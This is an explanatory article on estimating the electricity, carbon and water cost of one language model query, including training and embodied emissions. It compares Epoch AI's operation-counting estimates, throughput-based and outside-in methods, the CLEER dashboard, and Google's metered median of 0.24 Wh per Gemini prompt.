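# The energy and carbon cost of a language model query, with training emissions included

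## What counts as the footprint of one query

The footprint of a language model query is the electricity that computers use, and the greenhouse gases that power stations and factories emit, so that a system such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude can answer one prompt. Some of it comes from the data centre in the seconds after the prompt arrives, and some from training the model and making the chips months or years earlier. An estimate may include all of this or only the part from answering the prompt, which is one reason careful estimates differ widely for what looks like the same answer.

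### What the computers do

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its output depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Most models that people use have billions of them. To set the parameters, the developer trains the model by running a vast quantity of text through it and repeatedly adjusting them to improve its predictions of the next token. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, according to *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* in Science News. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar accelerators, which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time.

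Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. A developer trains a model more or less once but runs inference for every query.

A query is one prompt from a user together with everything the system does to answer it. An ordinary chat question usually needs only one request to the model, or model call. An agent, which works through a task in steps and may search the web or edit files along the way, can make dozens of calls for a single query. Treating an energy figure per call as a figure per query can therefore understate the energy used by a factor of several dozen.

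Each call has two stages. In prefill, the chips process the input, which includes the prompt, the earlier conversation and any documents or standing instructions the operator attaches, so a ten-word question can involve thousands of input tokens. In decode, the chips produce the output one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the model. Because only prefill can process many tokens at once, an output token normally takes more energy than an input token. Operators reduce this energy use by keeping the results of earlier prefill in memory, so that repeated text becomes cached input and needs far less computation the second time. They also use batching, which means serving many users' requests on the same chips at the same time.

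Chips process queries in batches, so a meter can measure the power drawn for a whole batch but not the share that belongs to one query. Even the company that owns the machines gets its per-query figure by dividing the total.

### From watt-hours to grams

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, so a device that draws one watt for an hour uses 3,600 joules, or one watt-hour (Wh). A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household electricity bills. Laboratory measurements are often in joules, and dividing by 3,600 converts them to watt-hours.

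As of late 2026, most estimates for an ordinary chat answer are near 0.3 Wh (1,080 joules), which a 1,000-watt oven uses in just over one second. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made much the same comparison in June 2025 for the average ChatGPT query. Science News judged his estimate reasonable because the research firm Epoch AI had reached a similar figure, but the experts it interviewed wanted to know what an "average" query was. Sasha Luccioni, then climate lead at the AI company Hugging Face, said a rigorous answer would have to be a range.

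The carbon footprint of a query depends on how much electricity it uses and where that electricity comes from. Emissions are usually measured in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (gCO2e), which puts methane and other greenhouse gases on one scale with carbon dioxide according to how much warming each causes. Grid carbon intensity is the number of grams emitted for each kilowatt-hour the grid supplies. For example, a query that uses 0.3 Wh on a grid with an intensity of 400 gCO2e/kWh causes 0.12 grams of emissions. Running it on identical chips on a grid with a tenth of that intensity would use the same energy but cause 0.012 grams.

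For this reason energy and carbon need separate accounts, and *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) separates them from the start. European law has so far dealt mainly with energy. The EU's AI Act makes providers of general-purpose models document their energy consumption, but the Green Software Foundation, a non-profit that develops standards for software emissions, objects that the Act does not require them to measure carbon or cover the manufacture of hardware. The foundation promotes its own standard as the remedy, but the gap it describes is real, because a reader with only the energy figure would have to guess which grid supplied the electricity to estimate the emissions.

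### The formula

The whole calculation fits on one line:

footprint per query = (electricity per query × grid carbon intensity) + share of embodied emissions + (training emissions ÷ lifetime queries)

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates of AI energy use, divides the electricity used per query into four parts: the accelerators, which are the chips that run the model; the host, meaning the ordinary processors and memory around them; idle machines kept ready for busy hours and breakdowns; and facility overhead, chiefly cooling and power conversion. Analysts usually account for the overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity of a data centre divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. At a PUE of 1.1, every watt-hour used by the computers requires another tenth of a watt-hour elsewhere in the building. A published figure for "energy per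 query" may count the accelerators alone or all four parts.

Multiplying this electricity by the grid's carbon intensity gives the emissions. Energy per query is in watt-hours and carbon intensity is in grams per kilowatt-hour, so the product has to be divided by 1,000 to give grams.

Embodied emissions come from making and transporting hardware and from building data centres. They occur before the first query is run, so an analyst has to choose how to divide them among queries. A common choice is to assign each query a share of a chip's manufacturing emissions in proportion to how long the query occupies the chip.

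The last term, amortised training emissions, is the emissions from training the model divided by the number of queries it answers before its owner retires it. The training emissions may or may not include those from experiments and failed runs. Outsiders rarely know the number of queries, and the owner can only forecast it while the model is still in service.

The training emissions assigned to each query depend on how many queries the model answers in its life. As an invented example, if training emitted 1,000 tonnes and the model answered one billion queries, each query would carry one gram of training emissions, more than eight times the 0.12 grams of electricity emissions worked out above. If it answered a hundred billion, each would carry 0.01 grams, less than a tenth of the electricity emissions.

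### Life cycle assessment

This formula is a small instance of life cycle assessment, a method industrial ecologists have long applied to manufactured goods. It adds up a product's environmental impacts from the extraction of raw materials, through manufacture, transport and use, to disposal. The international standards ISO 14040 and ISO 14044 set out its conceptual framework and technical requirements, respectively. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that AI researchers should adopt the method too, because their habit of measuring one training run or one inference in isolation misses the total. This habit also hides trade-offs. For instance, a reasoning model does more computation at inference to reach a performance that might otherwise have needed extra training, and a study of training alone would count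 the reduced training as a pure saving.

An assessment has four stages. The analyst defines the goal and scope, compiles an inventory of resources and emissions, converts the inventory into impacts such as warming, and interprets the result, looking for gaps in the data and for the part of the life cycle with the largest impact. Most of the disagreement about a query's footprint comes from two decisions in the first stage.

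The functional unit is the unit of service to which the analyst assigns the emissions. The choice depends on who is asking. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that a developer might use a set of trained models as the unit, and a customer might use a processed batch of queries. "One query" is an imprecise unit because it covers both a two-line reply from a small model and an hour of work by a coding agent. The per-query figures from OpenAI and Google are hard to compare partly because the workloads behind them are ambiguous, so they lack a common unit. The definition in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) also specifies a level of performance. A cheaper model that needs three attempts to give a usable answer has not delivered the same service as a more expensive one that needs a single attempt.

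The other decision is the system boundary, the list of activities that the estimate counts. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) covers the model from data collection through training to validation, and leaves out inference until real usage data exist. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) notes that Google's per-prompt figures for Gemini, by contrast, exclude training. Neither choice is wrong, but each gives only part of the formula. Fernandez and colleagues report that estimates of the water behind language models have differed by orders of magnitude, partly because only some included water used away from the data centre site. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* starts with these two decisions, first the boundary and then the unit.

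Fernandez and colleagues write the cost of a functional unit as follows:

cost per functional unit = cost per inference + (hardware time used × embodied cost ÷ hardware lifespan) + (experimentation cost + training cost) ÷ total lifetime inferences

"Cost" here can mean energy, emissions or another resource. For emissions, the first term is electricity use multiplied by the grid's carbon intensity. The second divides manufacturing emissions according to how long each job uses the hardware. The paper assumes that a GPU lasts four years, or about 35,000 hours, so a job that occupies one for an hour is assigned about one 35,000th of the emissions from making it. Read strictly, this rule doesn't assign a chip's idle hours to any job, and the paper acknowledges that how best to attribute embodied costs is an open research problem. The third term again covers training, and lists the developer's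 experiments alongside the training run so that they aren't accidentally left out.

The worked example is OLMo 2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. When the model has had little use, nearly all of the emissions per inference come from its development before release. As use grows, that share shrinks, and the total per inference falls towards the marginal emissions, which are those caused by one more inference. The total remains extremely sensitive to how long the model stays in use until it has served at least tens of billions of inferences. That threshold applies only to this model and this way of serving it. A larger model emits more in both training and use, so its threshold could be higher or lower.

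Popular commercial models may be far past any such threshold, and Fernandez and colleagues accept that for the largest models, the marginal energy use of inference may add up to nearly the right total. They cite reports from Meta and Google that put inference at 70% and 60% of the companies' AI power consumption. But at 60%, counting inference alone would leave out 40% of the power. For research models, which few people ever use, development uses most of the energy.

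### Why most figures are estimates

A harder objection is that outsiders lack the information for a life cycle assessment. Fernandez and colleagues answer that analysts can fill the gaps with representative averages and secondary sources. Most of the literature does this, so most numbers in circulation are estimates.

Of the 134 published figures in Bahi's database, 98 are calculated from a service's speed and assumptions about its hardware and how busy that hardware is, and only 22 are direct measurements. A single study supplies 91 of the 134. Among the sources Bahi reviewed, only three companies publish their own per-query figures. Google describes its measurement, OpenAI gave a number without a method, and Mistral AI reports emissions and water but no energy.

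Developers disclose even less about training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of what AI developers reveal, found that ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google, disclose none of the key information on the environmental impact of building their models. Google's published figure is for answering prompts, not training. Meta is the main exception among the large developers. It publishes GPU hours, hardware type and emissions for each release of its Llama models, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) found that 84% of language model use, measured in tokens, went through models with no environmental disclosure, and 2% through models whose developers had reported energy or emissions directly.

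The law may force companies to disclose some of this, though less than first seemed likely. California requires companies that do business in the state and have more than a billion dollars in revenue to report their direct emissions and those from the electricity they buy, with the first reports due in November 2026. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) puts the number of these companies at about 2,500, including the big AI companies. Hours before the deadline, a federal appeals court upheld this requirement but ruled that the supply-chain reports due in 2027 are illegal, which the state could still appeal.

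For AI, the lost supply-chain figures could be the important ones. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and Raimonde and Maxwell (2026), in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street*, pointed out that they might class the resulting emissions as supply-chain emissions. If they do, and the ruling stands, California's reports will include the data centres behind ChatGPT and Claude only in the totals of the companies that own them. Eric Masanet, who studies data centre energy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that hardly any technology company's report has a separate line for AI. Calculating grams per answer from a corporate total requires both that line and a count of queries.

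## How much electricity the chips use to answer

Company accounts rarely separate AI from everything else in a data centre, so most analysts start by calculating how much work the chips do for a single answer. That depends on how the chips read a prompt and write a reply, two tasks that use electricity very differently.

### Prefill, decode and batching

A model call begins with prefill, the stage that ends when the first output token appears. The chips turn each input token into a long list of numbers and pass these lists through the model's layers (several dozen in a large model), multiplying them by the parameters. In every layer, an operation called attention compares each token with the tokens before it, which is how earlier words affect the reading of later ones. For these comparisons, the chips compute two sets of numbers per token, called keys and values, and store them in the KV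 cache.

During decode, the chips repeatedly send the newest token through all the layers, comparing it with the stored keys and values of the earlier tokens, and pick the next token. These passes have to run in sequence because each one starts from the token the previous one produced.

Every pass uses energy on arithmetic and on fetching data from memory. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses figures for both on Nvidia's H100, a GPU common in AI data centres. One arithmetic operation takes 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and moving one bit out of the chip's main memory takes 11.68. A parameter usually occupies 16 bits, so fetching it takes about 187 picojoules, while the multiplication and addition the chip then performs with it take about one in total. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, fetching them all once takes nearly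 19 joules, and the arithmetic for one token takes about a tenth of a joule.

This imbalance is the main reason output tokens use more electricity than input tokens. During prefill, the chips fetch the parameters and apply them to hundreds or thousands of input tokens together, so each token accounts for a small share of the energy used by the fetch. During decode, each fetch produces only one token per request. *EnergyLens* (Palladino, Palermo and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats computing speed as the limit on prefill and memory speed as the limit on decode.

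Batching saves energy because several users can share each fetch of the model's parameters. On the figures above, repeatedly fetching the parameters for a 500-token answer would take 2.6 Wh for one user alone, but only 0.04 Wh per user in a batch of 64. In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues measured about 4 Wh per query for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on a research cluster that received few requests and didn't batch them.

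When Palladino and colleagues ran open models on Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips, each increase in batch size saved less energy per request than the one before. Part of the reason is that each user's KV cache is different, so the chip has to read each one separately.

Long inputs increase the energy used in both prefill and decode. Prefill has more tokens to process, and because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, ten times the input means about a hundred times the comparisons. Decode has a longer cache to read at every step. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), a study of the energy coding agents use, models closed systems with a cache shaped like that of Meta's open Llama 3. With 80 layers, the cache takes up about 330 kilobytes per token, so after a 10,000-token document the chips read more than three gigabytes for every new token they write. By the memory figure above, that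 takes about 0.3 joules, as much as one user's share of fetching the parameters in a batch of 64, and a bigger batch does not reduce it.

### Counting operations

One way to estimate the energy of an answer from outside is to count the arithmetic and ask how long a chip would need for it. Epoch AI did this in 2025 for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model, to check a widely repeated claim that a ChatGPT query uses 3 Wh. The calculation has three steps:

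100 billion active parameters × 2 operations × 500 output tokens = 10^14 operations

10^14 operations ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 operations per second × 10%) ≈ 1 second on one H100

1 second × 1,500 watts × 70% = 1,050 joules ≈ 0.3 Wh

OpenAI has not published any of the inputs to this estimate. Epoch AI had estimated that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters, possibly between 100 and 400 billion, and that it is probably a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. To be cautious, it used 400 billion and assumed that a quarter were active. Among open mixture-of-experts models, the ratio of total to active parameters ranges from about 3.6 to 1 in Mistral's Mixtral to almost 20 to 1 in DeepSeek-V3. The assumed answer length of 500 tokens is also deliberately high, since the average answer in a large dataset of chatbot conversations was about 260 tokens.

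Epoch AI's guess that the chips run at 10% of peak speed is the least certain number in its GPT-4o estimate and affects the result most. Chips spend much of decode waiting for memory, so they run far below their rated speed. Epoch AI supported the guess with prices. At full speed, a million tokens from Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that anyone can host, would have needed about 22 cents' worth of rented H100 time, but hosting companies charged about $3.50 on average. If they made no profit, their chips were running at about 6% of peak. That peak is for 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic in the GPT-4o estimate, so 6% of the 8-bit peak is about 13% of the 16-bit peak. The prices therefore fit the guess reasonably well, though any profit margin would mean busier chips and less energy per token.

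Epoch AI's figure of 1,500 watts per H100 includes the GPU's rated 700 watts and another 800 for its share of the server's processors, memory and fans and of the building's cooling. Microsoft researchers had measured GPUs at roughly 60% to 80% of rated power during inference, so Epoch AI assumed 70% and applied it to the whole 1,500 watts. Counting only the GPU would give about 0.14 Wh per answer, less than half the published figure.

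Changing one assumption at a time shows how far the result can move:

| Assumption changed | Energy per query |
|---|---|
| None (Epoch AI's settings) | 0.30 Wh |
| 260 output tokens, near the measured average | 0.15 Wh |
| 50 billion active parameters, a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate of the total | 0.15 Wh |
| 37 billion active parameters, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 0.11 Wh |
| 400 billion active parameters, as if GPT-4o were not a mixture of experts | 1.2 Wh |
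| Chips at 20% of peak speed | 0.15 Wh |
| Chips at 5% of peak speed | 0.6 Wh |
| 2,000 output tokens | 1.2 Wh |

The estimate multiplies several assumptions, so their errors compound. It falls to 0.08 Wh with 260 tokens and 50 billion active parameters, and rises to 2.4 Wh with 400 billion active parameters and 5% utilization. Epoch AI's own range is about 0.1 to 4 Wh.

The last row of the table accounts for much of the old 3 Wh estimate. Alex de Vries derived that figure in 2023 from an analysis that assumed 4,000 input and 2,000 output tokens per query. He converted the analysis to energy using the full rated power of servers with the older A100 chip. Epoch AI considers the token count the most important difference between the two estimates. Counting operations cannot test the assumed token count, because it depends on how people use ChatGPT.

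The three steps leave out input tokens because a typed question has few of them. For long inputs, Epoch AI added the energy for prefill and got about 2.5 Wh for 10,000 tokens, roughly a long magazine article, and almost 40 Wh for 100,000. That is about 0.8 joules per input token for the article and 1.4 for the longer text, compared with 2.1 joules per output token. The energy per input token rises because attention makes more comparisons per token as the input grows. Newer methods can avoid part of that growth, and Epoch AI thinks Google must have adopted some, because Gemini models accept a million tokens or more. Prefill runs only once per document, since later questions in the same conversation reuse the cache.

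Counting operations is quick and transparent, but the operations use only a small part of the electricity. At 0.52 picojoules each, 10^14 operations take 52 joules, or 0.014 Wh, about a twentieth of the published estimate. The rest goes to memory traffic, idle time, other server hardware and the building. The method accounts for most of this by guessing that chips run at a tenth of peak speed.

Epoch AI's newer figure, from *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), is higher, at about 0.6 Wh for the reply to a 100-word message to a free chatbot. It includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so it doesn't show that answering now takes twice the electricity.

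### Dividing power by throughput

A second method calculates energy per token by dividing the server's power by the number of tokens it produces per second. A server that draws 10 kilowatts and produces 10,000 tokens a second uses one joule per token, so a 500-token answer takes 500 joules, or 0.14 Wh. If the same server produces only 1,000 tokens a second because it has too few users, the answer takes up to 1.4 Wh.

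The throughput has to be that of the whole server, which users can't observe. A user who sees text appear at 50 tokens a second may be one of 200 people sharing the server, and would see the same speed if there were 20.

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft applied this method to large commercial services in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (*Joule*, 2026). They combined token throughput, server power and data centre overhead under conditions they considered realistic for services with many users. For models with more than 200 billion parameters on H100 servers, the median was 0.31 Wh per query, and the middle half of the modelled queries used between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Google's own median for a Gemini prompt, 0.24 Wh, falls within that range. The team concluded that prominent estimates that ignore production conditions are 4 to 20 times too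 high.

The match between 0.31 Wh and Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh is weaker support than it looks, because the two estimates are for different answer lengths. *Energy use of AI inference*, Mytton's blog post on the paper, gives a median of 300 output tokens for the standard query, while Epoch AI assumed 500. Dividing the median energy by the median number of output tokens gives about 3.7 joules per token for Oviedo and colleagues, compared with 2.1 for Epoch AI. For answers of the same length, the estimates would differ by a factor of about 1.8. This is fairly close for two independent methods, but anyone scaling an estimate to longer answers should start from the energy per token.

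The Microsoft team works for a company that runs data centres of the kind it describes, which gives it an advantage over most outsiders but also an interest in low numbers. Its results depend on servers being busy, which is plausible for ChatGPT in the afternoon but less so for a specialised model with few customers. A median is also a poor guide to a company's total consumption, because a few very long answers can use more electricity than thousands of short ones, raising the average but barely changing the median.

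### Metering open models

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model, run it and measure the electricity it uses. The best-known benchmark of this kind is ML.ENERGY, from Mosharaf Chowdhury's group at the University of Michigan. Its software reads the GPUs' power sensors while a model processes a set of requests, and the researchers divide the energy by the number of requests or tokens. Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that Chowdhury uses the university's own computing centre to calculate the electricity demand of open-source models. The group covered chat, problem solving, coding, and image and video generation, and for some tasks the energy use of open models differed by a factor of 300.

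Measuring electricity use directly removes the guesses about parameters, chip speed and power. But the tester still chooses the batch size, prompts and hardware, which may be very different from those of a commercial service. Epoch AI was therefore right to discount the 4 Wh measured for BLOOM as a guide to ChatGPT. GPU sensors also don't measure the power drawn by the rest of the server and the building, which Epoch AI estimates is more than the GPU draws.

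Researchers cannot meter every combination of model, chip and batch size, so several papers from 2026 fit formulas to a limited number of measurements. Palladino and colleagues used a program that searches for equations matching the data, and found a formula with twelve adjustable numbers. It adds the energy for prefill, the energy for decode and a fixed overhead, and the prefill and decode terms fall as the batch grows. When fitted to 50 measurements, the formula had an average error of 13.0%, compared with 49.0% for a standard machine learning method given the same 50. The formula is useful to operators who can run a few tests on their own machines, but less useful to outsiders, because the adjustable numbers have to be fitted again for each new model and chip, and none of the models in the study is close to the size of a commercial flagship.

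*Multi-Level Modeling of Large Language Model Inference Latency and Energy* (2026) starts with formulas for individual operations such as matrix multiplication, combines them to describe the model's larger blocks, and then uses machine learning to predict the energy the complete model uses.

Vartziotis and colleagues multiply the number of operations and the number of bits moved by the two H100 figures above, and adjust the memory part with factors fitted to published measurements. Their estimate covers only the GPU and treats each request separately, accounting for batching only through one of the fitted factors. Their shortcut for models when only the number of parameters is known looks doubtful. It assigns more energy to an input token than to an output token, 1.2 times as much for prompts of up to 2,048 tokens and 4 times as much above 10,240. For a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token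 reply, it would put the energy for reading at 60 times the energy for writing. Epoch AI's figures give a ratio of about seven, and even that comes from a calculation that leans towards high energy use.

### Inferring closed models from outside

Nobody outside the companies can measure the electricity that GPT, Claude or Gemini uses, but outsiders can time the models' replies to prompts. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) combined such timings with assumptions about the hardware to estimate energy use for 30 models. Most of the published figures in Bahi's database also come from this method.

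Jegham and colleagues multiply the time a request takes by its share of the server's power and by the data centre's PUE. The time is the wait for the first token, which covers prefill, plus the output length divided by the speed in tokens per second. The share of power has to be estimated from assumptions. They sorted models into five hardware classes by size and put closed flagships such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the largest, which uses all eight GPUs of a server with a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts. They assumed that the GPUs run at 45% to 60% of full power, that the other components run at half, and that eight requests share the server. Each request then accounts for about 650 watts, or 730 with the PUE of 1.12 they used for Microsoft's data centres. A short GPT-4o query, with 100 tokens in and 300 out, came to 0.42 Wh, or about two seconds at that power.

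The estimated energy is inversely proportional to the assumed batch size if the speed and the server's power stay the same. With 16 requests on the server, the 0.42 Wh would become 0.21 Wh. With 64, the batch size used in EcoLogits, an open-source tool for estimating the footprint of AI use, it would be 0.05 Wh. Jegham and colleagues justify small batches by noting that most services return a first token in under a second, which earlier studies had observed with batches of 4 to 16. This is reasonable evidence about prefill, but an operator can run prefill and decode on separate machines. In that case, the wait for the first token is little evidence of how many users share the machine that writes the answer.

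Estimates disagree on how much batch size matters. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, raising it from 16 to 64 lowers the total by only 2.4%, a small effect that results from the paper's formula, where batch size enters only the infrastructure part. Measurements by Palladino and colleagues suggest that real servers are more sensitive to batch size, at least while batches are small.

GPT-4o mini is a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, but Jegham and colleagues found that it generated 27% to 60% fewer tokens per second, depending on whether Microsoft or OpenAI served it. A smaller model on the same chips should be faster, so they concluded that OpenAI was running it on older A100 chips, which raises the energy estimate. Epoch AI also noticed that it was slow, but pointed out that an operator can serve a model more cheaply by letting it run more slowly, for instance by putting more users on each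 machine, which would lower the energy per query. Speed alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and it is an unreliable guide to energy use even on hardware that researchers control. In over 20% of the configurations that Palladino and colleagues tested, the fastest setup and the most energy-efficient one were different.

CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), which the consulting firm Sustainable AI Group published in September 2026, tries to replace some of these assumptions with measurements. The firm metered more than 20 open models, ranging from 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 test runs on known hardware, varying the batch size and how the model was spread over the chips. It then matched each closed model to the open models whose performance looked most similar, and estimated the closed model's energy use from the power curves it had measured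 for those open models. The matching still relies on speed, but the link between speed and energy is now based on tests of models up to frontier size.

Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* estimates the energy each model uses for the same task, with the same number of tokens to read and write. Its estimates differ by more than 30 times between models. The most capable tiers, including Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol, averaged almost four times the energy of light ones such as Haiku and Terra. These comparisons reflect energy per token, so a model that tends to write long answers will use more energy in practice than its ranking implies.

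CLEER also casts doubt on using a model's price to judge its size, which analysts often do because companies publish prices but keep model sizes secret. Epoch AI, for example, judged GPT-4o mini to be much smaller than GPT-4o because its price was less than a tenth as high. In about one in five of CLEER's comparisons between two models, the cheaper one had the higher estimated energy. Price is therefore usually right about which model uses less energy, but it is a poor guide to how much less.

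Two models that perform equally well may still have different numbers of active parameters, run on different chips or serve different numbers of users at once. Sustainable AI Group reduces this problem by calibrating its estimates against the few figures that companies have disclosed, so CLEER's agreement with those figures is partly built in. CLEER depends most on disclosed figures for Gemini, which Google runs on chips it designed, called TPUs. Outsiders have no tool to measure the energy use of TPUs, so CLEER starts from Google's published figure and scales it to other Gemini models by their observed speed. Errors in Google's figure would carry over to every Gemini estimate.

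The estimates also assume different data-centre overhead, which is unrelated to the models. The dashboard's default PUE is 1.45, the average for American data centres, while Jegham and colleagues used 1.12 for OpenAI's models. The higher figure raises the electricity estimate for the same computers by 29%. Users can change the default, but newcomers probably won't know that they should.

The dashboard is free, but companies can pay to connect its figures to their carbon accounts (Trellis, *Sustainable AI tools, frameworks and best practices*), so the firm has a commercial reason to promote the method. It has also published its data and code, and designed CLEER so that developers can replace the estimates with their own measurements. Boris Gamazaychikov, the firm's chief executive, said in Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) that he hoped any company that thought the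 numbers were badly wrong would prove it with data.

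## What companies have measured in their own data centres

The companies that run the models can avoid most of this guesswork because they can measure the electricity and count the prompts. Google, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral have published results, but only Google explained in detail how it metered the electricity, in a study of prompts to its Gemini app. The study also reports how much electricity goes to equipment other than the AI chips, an amount outsiders usually estimate with a rule of thumb.

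### Hosts, idle machines and cooling

An accelerator can't work without its host, which receives requests, groups them into batches and passes data to and from the accelerator. The host draws power whenever its accelerators are working.

A full account of the energy used per query includes a share of the electricity that standby machines use, because the service would be slow or unreliable without them.

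The building uses the rest, mostly for the fans, pumps and chillers that remove heat from the servers, which turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Google's sustainability chief, Brandt (2026), reports in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that Google's data centres have an average PUE of 1.09, compared with 1.54 in the Uptime Institute's 2025 industry survey. For the same amount of computing, the average data centre in the survey therefore uses six times as much electricity for overhead as Google's do.

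### How Google metered its prompts

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, tried to count all of this for text prompts to the Gemini app. They first listed every model behind the app, including the supporting ones that classify prompts, route them or score answers, and identified the machines that serve each model. They then read the power at the power supplies of the accelerators and hosts, and recorded how long each machine was assigned to a model and how much of that time it sat idle. For each model, they added up four quantities over all machines and hours:

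total energy = average power × time assigned × PUE

overhead = average power × time assigned × (PUE − 1)

idle energy = idle power × idle time

active energy = total energy − overhead − idle energy

They split the active energy between accelerators and hosts in proportion to the power each drew, and divided every component by the number of prompts users sent in the same period. The period is at least a day, so prompts still in progress at the start or end make a negligible difference.

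In an invented example, a server runs one model for 24 hours and draws an average of 5 kW, including six idle hours at 2 kW. It uses 120 kWh, and a PUE of 1.09 adds 10.8 kWh of building overhead. Of the 120 kWh, the server uses 12 while idle and 108 while active, and the host accounts for 30% of the active energy. If users sent 545,000 prompts that day, each one used 0.24 Wh: 0.14 for the accelerators, 0.06 for the host, 0.02 for idle time and 0.02 for building overhead.

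I chose those numbers to match Google's result for the median prompt in May 2025, which was 0.24 Wh, with the same four components.

Because the calculation uses metered energy and counted prompts, it avoids the assumptions that outsiders have to make. However, it spreads a model's energy evenly over its prompts, so a one-line reply is assigned the same share as a ten-page one.

| Component | Whole fleet | Most efficient tenth of data centres |
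|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.14 Wh | 0.10 Wh |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 0.04 Wh |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and power losses | 0.02 Wh | 0.01 Wh |
| Sum | 0.24 Wh | 0.17 Wh |

Google also published a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh for accelerator energy alone in the most efficient tenth of its data centres. It is meant to resemble a laboratory benchmark, where researchers keep a few chips busy and measure nothing else. *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025), a blog post on the study, called this "an optimistic scenario at best".

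The full figure is 2.4 times the narrow one. Counting the hosts, idle machines and building multiplies the accelerator energy by about 1.7, and measuring the whole fleet instead of only the best data centres accounts for the other factor of 1.4. Elsworth and colleagues attribute the second factor to busier machines at the best sites. That is plausible, but they chose those sites by energy per prompt, so some may have received shorter prompts or served lighter models.

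Anyone who has measured only the chips can multiply by the factor of 1.7 to estimate the total energy. AI Energy Score, a benchmark for open models, suggests adding 30% for processors and memory and applying a PUE of 1.2, which multiplies the chip energy by 1.56. *MIT Technology Review* doubled the chip energy. Epoch AI's figure of 1,500 watts for a 700-watt GPU is a factor of 2.1. Google's factor falls within this range, but it depends on the efficiency of Google's buildings. At the survey average PUE of 1.54, the factor for the same servers would be about 2.4.

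Elsworth and colleagues leave out the user's phone or computer and the internet connections that carry prompts to Google, because Google doesn't control them. They also leave out the network inside the data centre, which they estimate to be negligible for a text prompt, as well as data storage and training. They leave training to future work without giving a reason, and ITPro's *Google boasts that a single Gemini prompt uses roughly the same energy* criticised the study for the omission. The criticism is fair of any claim to a complete footprint, but less so of a measurement of the electricity used in answering.

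### Five drops of water

Data centres often cool their servers by evaporating water. Google estimates the water each prompt consumes by multiplying the energy its computers use, excluding the building's overhead, by the water its data centres consume per kilowatt-hour, which averaged 1.15 litres in 2024. For the median prompt, that gives 0.26 millilitres of evaporated water, or about five drops. Google returns about a fifth of the water it withdraws, so withdrawals would be roughly 0.33 millilitres.

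The actual amount of water a prompt uses depends on where and when it runs. An air-cooled site uses almost no water, and one with evaporative cooling uses more in hot, dry weather. Elsworth and colleagues apply an annual average across the fleet so that a model doesn't look more efficient just because they measured it in winter.

Google's figure excludes the water that power stations consume. *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) reported that researchers put the total far higher once they include it. This weakens the claim in Google's study that its result is orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 to 50 millilitres. The 45-millilitre estimate is Mistral's and includes the manufacture of servers, so it doesn't measure the same thing as Google's figure.

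### How Google calculated the median

Google calculates the 0.24 Wh median from each model's average energy per prompt, because it doesn't know the energy of individual prompts. It ranks the models from lowest to highest average, then adds up the prompts each one serves until it reaches half of all prompts. The average for the model at that point is the day's median.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an app uses three models. A small one answers 55% of prompts at 0.24 Wh each, a medium one answers 35% at 1 Wh, and a large one answers 10% at 10 Wh. The median is 0.24 Wh, but the mean is almost 1.5 Wh, about six times higher. If the large model's energy doubled, the mean would rise to about 2.5 Wh and the median wouldn't change. Google hasn't published its mean, so the size of the real gap isn't public.

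The method can also make the median jump suddenly. If the small model's share in the example fell from 55% to 49%, and the medium model's share rose by the same amount, the median would quadruple to 1 Wh while the mean would barely change. The median can drop just as suddenly, which is a reason for caution about the 33-fold fall in a year that Google also reports.

Google's published median of 0.24 Wh is the average energy per prompt for the model that sets the median, so long prompts to that model affect it. If a few long prompts raise the average, the figure may be somewhat too high for a typical prompt, though it is probably well below the mean for all prompts.

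Google prefers a median because the distribution is skewed and the outliers change a lot over time. Some outliers come from models with few users, whose machines are poorly utilised, and others from prompts with very high token counts. Elsworth and colleagues argue that a mean would follow these outliers and misrepresent the typical user. The median suits someone asking about an ordinary question, but not someone estimating the app's total, since it would miss most of the energy in the example above. The Decoder made a related objection, that comparing a prompt to nine seconds of television draws attention away from the billions of prompts that people send.

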